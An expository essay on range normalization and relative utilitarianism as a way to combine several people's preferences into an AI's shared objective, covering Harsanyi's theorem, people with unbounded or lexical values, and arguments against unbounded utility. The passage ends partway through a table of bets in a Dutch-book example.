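# Unbounded Utilities and Values With No Best or Worst Outcome

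## Putting different people's utilities on one scale

Range normalization is a method for combining several people's preferences into a single ranking of outcomes. It rescales each person's preferences so that their worst outcome scores 0 and their best scores 1. Relative utilitarianism ranks outcomes by the sum of these scores, and it is one candidate for the shared objective of an AI that has to serve many people. Range normalization assumes that everyone has a worst and a best outcome. Some people may not, because they want more money or more years of life without limit, or because they hold a value that no amount of anything else outweighs. Economists and philosophers have proposed several ways to handle these cases, and the proposals differ a good deal in how much influence they leave such people.

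In a simple example, a town has put an AI in charge of a plot of land with an old shrine on it. The AI can leave the plot alone (Preserve), put a few buildings on the edge of the grounds (Mixed), or clear the shrine and develop everything (Build). Ana wants a modest flat and is content once she has one. Ben wants income from the development and would always like more. Chloe puts the shrine above everything else.

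### Utility from choices between gambles

Ana and Ben both rank Build first, Mixed second and Preserve third, but Ana likes Mixed nearly as much as Build and Ben does not. In 1944 the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern showed how to measure such differences using choices between gambles. Suppose Ben can choose either Mixed for certain or a gamble that yields Build with probability p and Preserve otherwise. He takes the gamble when p is close to 1 and Mixed when p is close to 0, and at some value in between he is indifferent. If that value is 0.4, and Preserve counts as 0 for Ben and Build as 1, then Mixed is worth 0.4 to him. Ana would gain little from getting Build instead of Mixed, so she is indifferent only when p reaches 0.9, and Mixed is worth 0.9 to her. Chloe likes Preserve best and Build least, so for her Preserve counts as 1 and Build as 0. She is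 indifferent between Mixed and a gamble with a 0.8 chance of Preserve and a 0.2 chance of Build, so Mixed is worth 0.8 to her.

Numbers of this kind form a von Neumann–Morgenstern utility function, provided that the person's preferences obey the axioms of expected utility theory, which Karni and Weymark (2024), in *Impartiality and relative utilitarianism*, give as ordering, continuity and independence. Ordering means that the person can compare any two gambles and does so without going in circles. Continuity means that a small enough change in the probabilities never overturns a strict preference. Under independence, mixing two gambles with the same third gamble, in the same proportion, leaves their order as it was. Someone who satisfies all three always prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility, which is the utility of each outcome multiplied by its probability and summed:

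EU(p) = Σ p(x) · u(x)

Ben's choices between gambles determine his utility function u except for its zero and its unit. If u represents his preferences, so does a·u + b for any positive a and any b, but no other function does. Celsius and Fahrenheit are related in the same way. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025), a paper on training language models, contains a short proof. If two expected-utility functions u and v rank all gambles alike, then u = f(v) for some increasing function f. Mixing two gambles in the proportions λ and 1 − λ mixes their utilities in the same proportions, whether measured by u or v. Hence f(λs + (1 − λ)t) = λf(s) + (1 − λ)f(t) for all values s and t, and an increasing function with that property is a straight line.

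A sum of different people's utilities has no meaning until somebody settles the units. Suppose a clerk writes Ana's utilities on a scale from 0 to 10, Ben's from 0 to 100 and Chloe's from 0 to 5. Build then has the highest total, with 110 (10 + 100 + 0) against 53 for Mixed and 5 for Preserve. A second clerk multiplies Chloe's numbers by 100. The new numbers describe the same preferences, but Preserve now has the highest total, with 500 against 449 for Mixed and 110 for Build.

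### Harsanyi's theorem

Why add utilities in the first place? Mill, Sidgwick and Hare all argued for utilitarianism, but Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, in *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, observe that they took the summing for granted. The economist John Harsanyi supplied an argument for it in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955). Suppose that every person's preferences obey the expected utility axioms, and that the shared objective obeys them too. Suppose also that the shared objective satisfies the ex ante Pareto principle: if everyone prefers one gamble to another, it ranks that gamble higher. ("Ex ante" because the comparison comes before anyone knows how the gambles turn out.) Then the shared objective is a weighted sum of the individual utilities, up to a constant:

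U(x) = w₁u₁(x) + w₂u₂(x) + … + wₙuₙ(x) + c

The strong version of the principle adds that if at least one person strictly prefers a gamble and nobody objects, that gamble must rank strictly higher under the shared objective. The weights can then all be positive. For given utility functions, they are also unique if each person strictly prefers one gamble to another in some pair between which everyone else is indifferent.

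*Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (Peitler and Schlag, 2024) sketches a proof that helps explain why the planner's utility is a weighted sum of individual utilities. Suppose there are four options a, b, c and d, and for every person the utility of d equals that of a plus that of b minus that of c. Everyone is then indifferent between a coin toss over a and b and a coin toss over c and d. By the Pareto principle the planner must be indifferent too, so the planner's utility for d follows the same formula. Any such linear relation that holds for all the individuals must also hold for the planner, and only a weighted sum has this property.

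The theorem leaves the weights open. In *Revealed Relative Utilitarianism*, Börgers and Choo (2017) give two examples of planners who satisfy Harsanyi's conditions. One planner decides that anyone who ranks a above b has bad taste and gives that person almost no weight. The other gives extra weight to a person whose preferences are unlike everyone else's, to protect minorities. Because a weight multiplies a number whose unit is arbitrary, no weight is large or small by itself. Doubling Ben's utilities and halving his weight leaves the shared objective unchanged.

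### Why the weights matter for AI

An algorithm whose decisions affect several people poses a problem of social choice. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) objects that reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a model on people's judgements of its answers, largely sidesteps this problem. *The Sign Estimator* (2025) adopts Harsanyi's solution, citing his theorem as a reason to learn a single reward function that adds up the users' utilities.

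*Policy Aggregation* (2024) points out that doubling one person's reward function doesn't change what that person would choose, but can change which behaviour maximizes the sum of everyone's rewards. Observing people's choices therefore cannot settle which version of the function to use, and the paper strongly favours methods whose results do not depend on it. Range normalization is one such method.

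Harsanyi's theorem also assumes that people agree about the probabilities. When they disagree, fixed weights serve them badly by their own judgment. *Servant of Many Masters* (2017) shows that an agent working for several principals with different beliefs should, over time, give more priority to those whose predictions better fit what it observes, much as if the principals had bet on their predictions.

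Some researchers would rather not aggregate preferences. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, argue that people often have no settled preference between very different goods, and that comparing one person's gain with another's needs a moral justification that utility theory cannot provide. They add that no central system could compute the optimum for humanity and that no developer has an incentive to build one. They would instead align many separate AI systems with norms that the affected parties agree on. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) likewise calls on the field to face the weaknesses of utility maximization and rational choice theory. The computational objection matters little when an AI has only three options and three people to consider, but the comparison still needs a moral justification. Defenders of range normalization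 mostly accept this, and offer their rule as a fair way to compare people rather than a measure of how much each person enjoys things.

### Dividing by the range

Write mᵢ for the lowest utility that person i assigns to any outcome under consideration and Mᵢ for the highest. The normalized score is

sᵢ(x) = (uᵢ(x) − mᵢ) / (Mᵢ − mᵢ)

Multiplying out gives uᵢ(x)/(Mᵢ − mᵢ) minus a constant that is the same for every outcome. The constant cannot affect a comparison, so adding the scores amounts to adding the original utilities with the weights

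wᵢ = 1 / (Mᵢ − mᵢ)

This is Harsanyi's formula with the unspecified weights filled in. Each person's weight is one divided by their range. The table applies the formula to the first clerk's numbers, with the normalized scores in brackets.

| | Ana | Ben | Chloe | Sum of raw utilities | Sum of scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preserve | 0 (0) | 0 (0) | 5 (1) | 5 | 1 |
| Mixed | 9 (0.9) | 40 (0.4) | 4 (0.8) | 53 | 2.1 |
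| Build | 10 (1) | 100 (1) | 0 (0) | 110 | 2 |
| Weight | 1/10 | 1/100 | 1/5 | | |

Mixed now wins narrowly. Ben's weight is a twentieth of Chloe's, which only cancels the larger numbers the clerk happened to use for him. Each of the three people adds exactly 1 more to the total under their best option than under their worst. The second clerk's numbers for Chloe give the same result, since her range grows to 500 and her weight shrinks to 1/500.

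The idea of putting each person's utilities on a 0–1 scale is older than its name. Fleurbaey and Zuber (2021), in *Fair Utilitarianism*, note that Kenneth Arrow credited it in 1951 to Abraham Kaplan, apparently from conversation, and that people have criticized it almost as often as they have proposed it. Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa objected that if a rich person and a poor person gamble over a dollar, a 0–1 scale for that gamble counts the dollar the same for both. Defenders such as John Isbell and Uzi Segal reply that the scale is a principle of fair treatment, not a claim that the two enjoy the dollar equally. I think this reply has force, but it makes the rule only as persuasive as that principle of fairness.

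Arrow worried that a new option can change the scores of the old ones. Suppose the town's list gains a fourth option, Restore, which rebuilds the ruined parts of the shrine. Chloe gives it 10 on the first clerk's scale, twice as much as Preserve, while Ana and Ben see no difference between the two. This doubles Chloe's range, so her weight falls from 1/5 to 1/10. Mixed drops to 1.7 (0.9 + 0.4 + 0.4), Build stays at 2, and Restore gets 1. The AI now chooses Build and clears the shrine, because the list includes an option Chloe prefers to Preserve. Karni and Weymark, who favour the rule, describe this kind of reversal and call it arguably unsatisfactory.

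### Axioms for relative utilitarianism

Arrow proved that no rule for combining people's rankings can satisfy all of a short list of reasonable conditions. One of them, independence of irrelevant alternatives, requires the planner's choice among some options to depend only on people's preferences over those options. In *Relative Utilitarianism*, Dhillon and Mertens (1999) weakened Arrow's conditions, mainly to let the strength of preferences count, and proved that the only rule that satisfies the weaker conditions is normalizing each person's utilities to run from 0 to 1 and adding them.

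*Belief-Averaging and Relative Utilitarianism* (Brandl, 2020) gives an example of what the change allows. One person assigns utilities 1, 0 and α to options f, g and h, and another assigns 0, 1 and α. Under Arrow's condition, the shared ranking must be the same for every α strictly between 0 and 1. Relative utilitarianism gives f and g a total of 1 each and h a total of 2α, so the compromise h ranks last when both people think it nearly worthless and first when both think it nearly perfect. Brandl's theorem extends the rule to people with different beliefs by averaging their beliefs and adding their normalized utilities.

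Others reached the same rule from different starting points. In 1998 Edi Karni divided each person's utility by its range. He justified this with the moral assumption that people are equally well off when each has the same chance of their best outcome and otherwise gets their worst. In *Let's Agree That All Dictatorships Are Equally Bad* (2000), Segal derived the rule for dividing a bundle of resources.

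Börgers and Choo imagine an observer who watches a planner and works out the rate at which the planner trades one person's chance of their best outcome against another's. Their separability axiom makes the rate between two people depend only on those two people's preferences, which rules out minority protection. Their invariance axiom keeps the rate the same when people change their minds only about redundant options, which are options that everyone considers equivalent to the same gamble over the rest. Together with separability, it rules out the penalty for bad taste. Anonymity, which treats all people alike, then makes every rate equal to 1. Börgers and Choo present this as a description of how a planner might behave and do not argue that planners should behave this way.

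Karni and Weymark add only one axiom, impartiality, to Harsanyi's. It says that if two people have opposite and equally strong preferences between two gambles, and everyone else is indifferent, the planner must be indifferent too. If the strength is d on both sides, Harsanyi's formula gives wⱼd − wₖd = 0, so the two people's weights are equal. The same argument applies to every other pair. The proof is short because Karni and Weymark define strength on the 0–1 scale from the outset. Amartya Sen, and later Weymark himself, had argued against Harsanyi that preferences between gambles do not show that von Neumann–Morgenstern numbers measure anyone's well-being, since any increasing transformation of the expected utilities represents the same preferences. Karni and Weymark respond with an explicit value judgement that differences on the 0–1 scale are the ones that should count.

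### Scaling to the menu or to everything possible

Peitler and Schlag stay closer to Arrow, and their version shows most clearly where the best and worst outcomes enter. They distinguish the menu, which is the set of options now open to the planner, from the set of all possible alternatives in the setting. They require throughout that the planner's ranking obey expected utility (rationality), satisfy the strong Pareto principle, and not depend on who holds which preferences (anonymity). They then consider Arrow's two restrictions on information. Independence of irrelevant alternatives keeps preferences about options outside the menu from affecting the ranking. Menu independence, which Arrow assumed without stating it, means that removing an option from the menu does not change the ranking of the others. No rule satisfies both restrictions and the other three axioms.

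A case from David Pearce illustrates the trouble. Four healthy children get 1,001 toys each under x and 1,000 under y. A fifth child dies of an illness under x and recovers under y. If the scale includes only x and y, the four healthy children each score x at 1 and y at 0, and the fifth does the reverse, so x wins by 4 to 1. If it also includes the possible outcomes in which one of the healthy children dies, the missing toy barely lowers those four children's scores for y, and y wins with nearly 5 against 4.

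Peitler and Schlag's remedy weakens one restriction at a time, using a notion of comparability. An option is comparable to a set of others if each person is indifferent between it and some gamble over that set, though the gamble may differ from person to person. If the set is finite, this means that each person ranks the option between their own worst and best options in the set.

- Keep independence of irrelevant alternatives, and require menu independence only when the removed options are comparable to those that remain. The one rule left is *menu-contingent utilitarianism*: scale each person's utility from 0 to 1 over the menu, and add.
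- Keep menu independence, and let the planner ignore preferences about outside options only where those options are comparable to the rest. The one rule left is *setting-contingent utilitarianism*: scale each person's utility from 0 to 1 over all possible alternatives, and add.

Both theorems assume at least 2n + 4 possible alternatives for n people, so at least ten for Ana, Ben and Chloe. The two rules can disagree sharply. Under the first, Restore lowers Chloe's weight only once it is on the menu, while under the second it lowers her weight whenever it is possible, even if it isn't on the menu.

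A market example from the same paper shows roughly how large the weights can be. A firm with no production costs can charge students $20 and adults $35, or charge everybody $30. Separate prices leave students with a surplus (the value of what they buy beyond what they pay) of $10,000 and adults with $61,250. The single price leaves them with $2,500 and $80,000, which is more in total. The best possible case for each group is a price of zero, which sets the range of surplus at $40,000 for students and $245,000 for adults. Dividing by these ranges gives each group 0.25 under separate prices, and gives students about 0.06 and adults about 0.33 under the single price. If the groups are equally large, relative utilitarianism favours separate prices, because it counts a dollar of student surplus about six times as much as a dollar of adult surplus.

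The proof of equal weights uses what Peitler and Schlag call polar alternatives, each best for one person and worst for everyone else. With three people, the scores of the polar alternatives are (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). The axioms make the planner indifferent between them, and Harsanyi's formula values them at w₁, w₂ and w₃, so the weights are equal. Adding the options on the real menu does not change this indifference, because they are all comparable to the polar ones. The weights remain equal when the polar alternatives are then removed.

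With finitely many alternatives, every person has a best and a worst. In an appendix, Peitler and Schlag consider infinite sets, where utilities may be unbounded and the normalization impossible. They impose their axioms only on societies in which each individual has a best and a worst among all possible alternatives. If a menu comes ever closer to someone's best outcome without containing it, they use the limit as the top of that person's scale. But if Ben's utility rises without end over the possible alternatives, the theorems leave his weight undefined, rather than zero. Ana's and Chloe's weights are undefined too, because a single person without a best outcome takes the whole society outside the domain. Brandl likewise assumes bounded utility functions from the start. The excluded case is not unusual in economics. As Fleurbaey and Zuber remark, when outcomes are amounts of income or consumption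 and people always want more, nobody has a best outcome.

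## Four ways a person can lack a best or worst outcome

Range normalization gives each person a weight of 1/(M − m), where M and m are the top and bottom of that person's utility. A person can lack a best or worst outcome for different reasons, and in some cases the formula still works.

Suppose the town's AI controls 1,000 units of some resource as well as the plot with the shrine. If Ana receives a units, her utility is 1 − e^(−a). One unit brings her to 0.63, three to 0.95 and ten to 0.99995. Ben's utility is the number of units he receives. Chloe ranks any outcome in which the shrine, her holy site, stays intact above any outcome in which it doesn't. If the shrine's fate is the same in two outcomes, she prefers the one in which she is more comfortable. Ordinary numbers could describe her view of Preserve, Mixed and Build because those options differed for her only in what happened to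 the shrine, but now the outcomes also differ in how comfortable she is.

### Utility without a limit

Ben prefers 1,001 units to 1,000, and a million to either. His utility has no upper limit over all imaginable amounts, so its range is infinite and the formula has no finite number to divide by. Treating 1/∞ as zero would give Ben no weight, so the AI would give Ana all 1,000 units, even though ten would bring her utility within 0.00005 of its upper limit.

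Some moral views have the same structure. In Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* (2025), Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill classify unbounded views by how the highest achievable value grows with the resources available. On a linear view, twice the resources can produce twice the value. Total utilitarianism, which adds up everyone's wellbeing, is roughly linear at large scales. About 20 billion galaxies are within humanity's reach, so on a linear view an ideal society that filled only the Milky Way would achieve about one 20-billionth of the possible value. On a superlinear view, doubling the resources more than doubles the value, and on a sublinear view it less than doubles it. A sublinear view can still be unbounded. For example, if value equals the square root of the number of units of resources, it grows more and more slowly but has no upper limit, and it reaches a million at a trillion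 units. Range normalization fails for all of these views.

Moorhouse and MacAskill set superlinear views aside as implausible, partly because someone who held one would accept a high risk of extinction for a chance to settle space slightly faster. Ruling out implausible views is a reasonable way to decide which moral view to believe, but it's harder to justify in an AI that serves many people. A planner who discounts Ben's preferences because they are implausible resembles Börgers and Choo's planner, who gives little weight to people with bad taste. Some philosophers argue that unbounded utilities are incoherent, which would be a stronger reason to set them aside.

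A range of utilities is infinite even if it is unbounded at only one end. Strict negative utilitarianism, which counts only suffering, has a best outcome (no suffering) but no worst one, because there could always be more suffering. Moorhouse and MacAskill find the lack of a lower bound plausible well beyond negative utilitarianism. However bad a dystopia is, it seems that making it larger or its suffering more intense could make it twice as bad. They add that a lower bound has strange consequences. For someone whose utility is already near the bound, a vast amount of extra suffering makes almost no difference, so a small benefit elsewhere would justify that suffering.

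A finite but very low floor also causes trouble. In one of their illustrations, two views agree that extinction is worth 0 and the best feasible future 1, but one puts the worst feasible future at −1 and the other at −10,000. Suppose two people hold these views and an AI rescales both views to the same range, from worst future to best. The step from extinction to the best future takes up half of the first person's scale and about a ten-thousandth of the second's. In a choice between those two outcomes, the first person therefore gets about 5,000 times as much weight as the second, even though they disagree only about how bad the worst future is.

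### A limit that utility never reaches

If the supply of units were endless, Ana would have no best outcome either, because another unit always adds a little to her utility. But her utility never goes above 1 and gets arbitrarily close to it, so 1 is its supremum, or least upper bound. Using the supremum as M gives Ana a range of 1 and a weight of 1. The same method works for someone whose utility is 1 − 1/n, which takes the values 0, 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on. No outcome has a utility of exactly 1, but the weight depends only on the distance between the two ends of the range. An AI that could create units without end might have no best action, since it could always do slightly better, but it could still scale Ana's utility.

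Ana and Ben choose differently between gambles. Suppose each has one unit and can swap it for a chance at a larger prize, with nothing if they lose. Ben is indifferent when the gamble offers a 10% chance of ten units, a 0.1% chance of 1,000 or a one-in-a-million chance of a million. Ana insists on at least a 63% chance, however large the prize. As the prize grows, the probability a person requires falls towards zero if their utility has no limit, but levels off above zero if it does.

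Many people's ideas of a good future resemble Ana's utility. Moorhouse and MacAskill describe a "common-sense utopia" in which a hundred billion people live free and happy lives in or near the solar system. In their illustration, this utopia achieves 0.8 of the value of the best feasible future on the bounded views and 0.0001 on the unbounded linear view.

A bounded view can also behave like a linear one. If the bound applies to the value of the whole universe, everything humanity does may be a tiny part of the total, and a short enough piece of a curve is almost straight. For example, suppose Ben's utility is now bounded and equals 1 − e^(−b/1,000,000), where b is his number of units. Between 0 and 1,000 units, the halfway point in resources is 50.01% of the way up his scale, so if the AI scales his utility over that range, his scores are almost the same as before. A person behaves like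 Ana in practice only if their limit is low enough for the available resources to bring them near it.

### Lexical values

Ben's utility is a finite number for every outcome, and his problem is only that the list of outcomes has no end. For Chloe no such numbers exist, even if there are only a few outcomes. Suppose she can have a warm house for certain with the shrine destroyed, or take a gamble that may save the shrine but otherwise leaves her with neither. If she puts the shrine first in gambles too, she takes the gamble at any probability above zero. No probability makes her indifferent between the two options, so there is none from which to calculate a utility.

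No finite utility for saving the shrine fits Chloe's preferences. If saving it had utility D and the warm house had utility d, she would prefer the house whenever the chance of saving the shrine was below d/D, but she never prefers the house. Making D infinite doesn't help, because a 1% chance and a 99% chance of saving the shrine would then both have infinite expected utility, and she prefers the 99% chance. Her preferences violate continuity, one of the axioms behind Harsanyi's theorem, so she has no utility function to put into the normalization formula.

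Sandberg and Manheim (2021), in *What Is the Upper Limit of Value?*, describe someone who would not give up a life for any number of bananas. If the amounts of everything are limited, giving each outcome a single number can still represent how she ranks outcomes that are certain. The mass of the Milky Way would make about 2 × 10^43 bananas, so counting a life as worth slightly more than that many bananas preserves her ranking, though not her choices between gambles.

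Absolute moral prohibitions raise the same difficulty, but some views only look absolute. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord, in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, describe a view that forbids lying unless the lie does as much good as saving 10^100 lives. This view bans lying in practice, but a finite number can represent how wrong it takes lying to be.

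The simplest way to fit an absolutist onto a 0–1 scale is to count compliance as 1 and violation as 0. In *Moral Uncertainty*, MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020) show how much influence this can give an absolutist theory. Sophie is 99% confident in a bounded form of utilitarianism, whose scale runs from ten billion lives of agony to ten billion happy lives. She gives the remaining 1% to a theory that absolutely forbids lying. A murderer comes to her door, and she can save her family by lying. Lying would take her from 1 to 0 on the absolutist scale, while her family's lives make up less than a billionth of the utilitarian scale. Under range normalization, Sophie therefore should not lie, even if her confidence in the absolutist theory were only 0.000001%.

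MacAskill and his co-authors treat this as a reason to reject range normalization. A similar scale for Chloe seems less alarming, because the loss of the shrine would count exactly as much as Ben's going from 1,000 units to none, and a defender of relative utilitarianism could call that fair. Sophie's family counts for so little because the utilitarian scale includes outcomes far larger than anything at stake at her door.

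### Conceivable and attainable outcomes

Sophie's case belongs to the study of moral uncertainty, where Ted Lockhart proposed a version of the same rule in 2000. He suggested that someone unsure which moral theory is right should treat the theories' best options in each decision as equally right and their worst options as equally wrong. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues prove that any such scaling within each decision can produce cycles, ranking A over B, B over C, and C over A. One remedy is to fix each theory's scale once, over every conceivable option. Sepielli considered this version in *Moral uncertainty and the principle of equity among moral theories* (2013) and objected that many theories have no best or worst conceivable option.

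If a theory's values approach a limit, the limit can serve as the missing endpoint. The objection still applies to linear views, views without a floor and lexical views, and equally to people who hold them. Sepielli also doubts that fairness can justify Lockhart's rule, since a theory can't be treated unfairly. Sepielli's doubt does not apply to Ana, Ben and Chloe, who are people.

Another response is to scale each person's utility only over the attainable set, the outcomes the AI could bring about. Ben would like a trillion units, but this AI has 1,000, so his attainable range is 1,000 and his weight is 1/1,000.

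Sandberg and Manheim argue that the range of outcomes anyone can attain is finite. Nothing travels faster than light, so the matter within reach grows at most with the cube of time, and over 100,000 years humanity cannot get beyond the Milky Way and its surroundings. Sandberg and Manheim imagine turning all the mass there into people, about 4 × 10^40 of them, each producing $1 million a year. After 100,000 years the total would be $4 × 10^51, a return of only 0.08% a year on everything humanity could invest today. If the economy instead grew by 2% a year, it would become 10^860 times larger over the same period. They conclude that the value at stake in any decision is finite unless current physics is wrong in fairly fundamental ways. They admit they cannot rule this out, and someone who takes the possibility seriously may not accept that the range is finite.

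A person's range can also be infinite when resources are finite. If Ben's utility were the natural logarithm of his units, it would fall without limit as his units approached zero, so his range would be infinite even within the AI's 1,000 units.

### Dividing the 1,000 units

Chloe's lexical preferences have no scale yet, so consider only Ana and Ben. The most Ana can get from 1,000 units is 1 − e^(−1000), which is 1 for all practical purposes. If the AI gives her a units and Ben the rest, the sum of their scores is

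S(a) = 1 − e^(−a) + (1000 − a)/1000

Ana's score rises at the rate e^(−a) as she gets more, and Ben's falls at the rate 1/1000. The AI should keep giving units to Ana until the two rates are equal:

e^(−a) = 1/1000, so a = ln 1000 ≈ 6.9

Ana gets about 6.9 units and scores 0.999. Ben gets about 993 and scores 0.993.

Ben's weight is so small that each unit he receives adds only a thousandth to the shared objective, while Ana's first unit adds 0.63. He still receives 99.3% of the units, because once Ana has about seven, another would add less than a thousandth. His share rises as the AI's resources grow.

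| Units available | Ben's weight | Ana gets | Ben gets | Ben's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1/10 | 2.3 | 7.7 | 77% |
| 1,000 | 1/1,000 | 6.9 | 993.1 | 99.3% |
| 1,000,000 | 1/1,000,000 | 13.8 | 999,986.2 | 99.999% |

If the AI added the utilities as first written, with a weight of 1 for both people, Ben would get all 1,000 units, because even Ana's first unit would add less to her utility than to his. Compared with that, range normalization divides Ben's weight by 1,000 and moves about seven units from him to Ana. If Ana's weight is 1 and Ben's is w, she gets ln(1/w) units, up to the 1,000 available, so halving Ben's weight moves only 0.69 units from him to her.

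Ben's large share depends on how quickly Ana's utility levels off. If her utility were 1 − 1/(a + 1), which approaches its limit more slowly, she would get about 31 units. If her utility function were the same as Ben's, every division of the units would give the same total utility.

Weight matters more when Ana's and Ben's interests seriously conflict. Suppose there is a 70% chance that a flood will destroy everything Ana receives, and the AI can prevent it by using 600 units. Prevention raises Ana's expected score by about 0.7 and lowers Ben's by 0.6, so the AI prevents the flood. Ben loses 600 units so that Ana is sure to keep seven. If a million units were available, the AI would be willing to use almost 700,000 of them to prevent the same flood.

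The choice of outcomes for Ben's scale can therefore matter a lot even when it barely changes his share. Moorhouse and MacAskill object to scaling moral views from the worst feasible future to the best, because the result depends on the size of the universe. Around the 1920s, cosmologists began to realize that the part of the universe humanity could affect was over a billion times larger than they had thought. Moorhouse and MacAskill call it absurd that, under this kind of scaling, this discovery would have cut the weight of an unbounded view to less than a billionth of what it was, even in choices whose effects had not changed.

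The same thing can happen to Ben if his scale covers everything anyone could physically attain. Suppose everyone believes that at most 1,000 units could ever exist, and then astronomers discover a billion times as many, all beyond this AI's reach. Ben's weight falls from 1/1,000 to 1/10^12. The AI still has 1,000 units to divide, and it moves about 21 of them from Ben to Ana, leaving him with 972. But those 972 units now add less than a billionth to the shared objective, so the AI would give up all of them to spare Ana a one-in-a-hundred-million risk of losing what she has.

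## Whether a coherent person can have unbounded utility

One way to give Ben a weight is to replace his utility function with one that has a limit. This overrides his values, unless nobody can coherently want more without end, in which case it corrects a mistake in his account of what he wants. Decision theorists disagree about whether such a want can be coherent, and most of the arguments against unbounded utility come from an old puzzle about gambling.

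### The St Petersburg gamble

Someone tosses a fair coin until it lands heads. Ben gets 2 units if that happens on the first toss, 4 if it happens on the second, 8 on the third, and 2^n on toss number n. The chance that the first heads comes on toss n is 1/2^n, so each possible length of the game adds 1 unit to the expected prize:

½ · 2 + ¼ · 4 + ⅛ · 8 + … = 1 + 1 + 1 + …

The sum grows without limit. In *Infinite Prospects*, Russell and Isaacs (2020) value the gamble without summing an infinite series. Suppose the game pays nothing if heads has not come up within n tosses. This shortened game has finitely many outcomes and is worth n units to Ben. The full game never pays less and sometimes pays more, so it is worth more than n units for every n. Ben would therefore give up all of the AI's 1,000 units for a ticket, even though the ticket has a 511/512 chance of paying 512 units or less.

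An infinite prize would not be worth exactly as much to Ben as the ticket either, because the ticket always pays a finite amount, and anything better than every finite amount is better than the ticket. Ben prefers the ticket to every prize it could pay, and no outcome, real or imaginary, is worth exactly as much to him as the ticket.

In 1738 Daniel Bernoulli tried to solve the puzzle by supposing that utility grows more slowly than money. If Ben's utility were the base-2 logarithm of his units, the prizes would have utilities of 1, 2, 3 and so on, and the ticket would be worth only as much as 4 units for certain. But the puzzle returns if the prizes are 4, 16, 256, 65,536 units and so on, each the square of the one before. Their utilities are then 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, and the expected utility is infinite again.

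The same method works for any utility function without an upper limit. For each n, choose an outcome with a utility of at least 2^n, which exists because utility has no upper limit, and give it a probability of 1/2^n. Each outcome then adds at least 1 to the expected utility, so the total is infinite. If utility has no lower limit, the same method produces an infinitely bad gamble.

*Relative Net Utility and the Saint Petersburg Paradox* (2019) credits Karl Menger with noticing in 1934 that only a bounded utility function avoids the paradox, and Kenneth Arrow with a 1970 theorem that utility must have an upper and a lower bound. *Menger 1934 revisited* (2011) disputes Menger's conclusion, arguing that a questionable step in Bernoulli's mathematics misled Menger about when a player gains at every ticket price. The recipe above does not involve a ticket price, so this objection does not apply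 to it.

### A gamble that is better than itself

There is a short proof against unbounded preferences that does not use expected utility or any numbers for utility. It applies even if the puzzle shows only that expected utility is the wrong tool for infinite gambles. The proof needs three assumptions.

- *Antisymmetry.* Ben never prefers A to B and also B to A.
- *Unboundedness.* There is a baseline and an endless sequence of outcomes, each more than twice as good as the one before. "More than twice as good" means that Ben would rather toss a coin between the baseline and the next outcome than have the current one for certain. He also prefers a coin toss between the baseline and the first outcome to the baseline itself.
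- *Dominance.* If every possible result of a gamble is replaced by something Ben prefers, he prefers the new gamble, even if there are infinitely many possible results.

Ben's baseline is nothing, and the outcomes are 1, 3, 9, 27 units and so on. The first two columns of the table describe a gamble, and the third gives a replacement for each result. In every row, Ben prefers the replacement to the original result.

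| Chance | Result | Replacement: a coin toss between |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | nothing | nothing and 1 unit |
| 1/4 | 1 unit | nothing and 3 units |
| 1/8 | 3 units | nothing and 9 units |
| 1/16 | 9 units | nothing and 27 units |
| … | … | … |

Dominance implies that Ben prefers the gamble with the replacements. His chance of getting nothing in that gamble is the sum of half of each number in the first column, or 1/4 + 1/8 + 1/16 + … = 1/2. His chance of getting 1 unit is half of 1/2, or 1/4. His chance of 3 units is 1/8, of 9 units 1/16, and so on. These are the same chances he started with, so Ben prefers the gamble to itself, which antisymmetry forbids.

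Nobody can build this gamble for Ana. Her utility reaches half its limit at about 0.7 units, so no outcome is more than twice as good as having that much.

Ben could give up dominance, but if his utility has no lower limit either, he has to give up a principle that is even harder to deny. The principle is that a mixture of gambles, each worse than the status quo, is worse than the status quo, and that a mixture of better ones is better. Take a gamble with a 1/2 chance of gaining 1 unit, a 1/4 chance of losing 3, a 1/8 chance of gaining 9, a 1/16 chance of losing 27, and so on. The first two results contribute 1/2 − 3/4 to the expectation, which is negative, and so does every later pair, so the gamble is a mixture of bad gambles. But if the first result, a gain, is left on its own and the pairing starts from the second, the first pair contributes −3/4 + 9/8, which is positive, and so does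 every later pair. The gamble is then also a mixture of good gambles, and the principle implies that it is both worse and better than the status quo. Total utilitarianism is open to this version of the argument, since it puts no limit on how good or how bad the world can be.

### Sure losses and bad trades

In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage derived probability and utility from axioms about preferences. One axiom, P7, governs gambles with infinitely many outcomes. Roughly, if Ben would rather have A than any result B could produce, he must not prefer B to A. Ben's preferences about two St Petersburg tickets violate this axiom. He prefers the first ticket, unused, to anything that the second plus one extra unit could pay. But the two tickets are equally good, so he also prefers the second ticket plus the extra unit to the first ticket alone.

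Savage's axioms imply that utility is bounded if they include P7. Without P7, the axioms don't guarantee that expected utility matches a person's preferences when a gamble has infinitely many outcomes. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem doesn't guarantee this either, as *VNM agents and lotteries involving an infinite number of possible outcomes* points out.

In 1999 the philosopher Vann McGee tried to show that a person with unbounded utility can be led to accept a Dutch book, a set of bets that each look favourable but together guarantee a loss. Yudkowsky's *Trust in Bayes* restates McGee's argument. For Ben, such a set could again involve tossing a coin until it lands heads.

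| Bet | Ben loses | Ben gains | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 if heads comes on toss 1 | 3 if on toss 2 | 1/4 |
| 2 | 4 if on toss 2 | 9 if on toss 3 | 1/8 |
| 3 | 10 if on toss 3 | 21 if on toss 4 | 1/16 |
| … | … | … | … |

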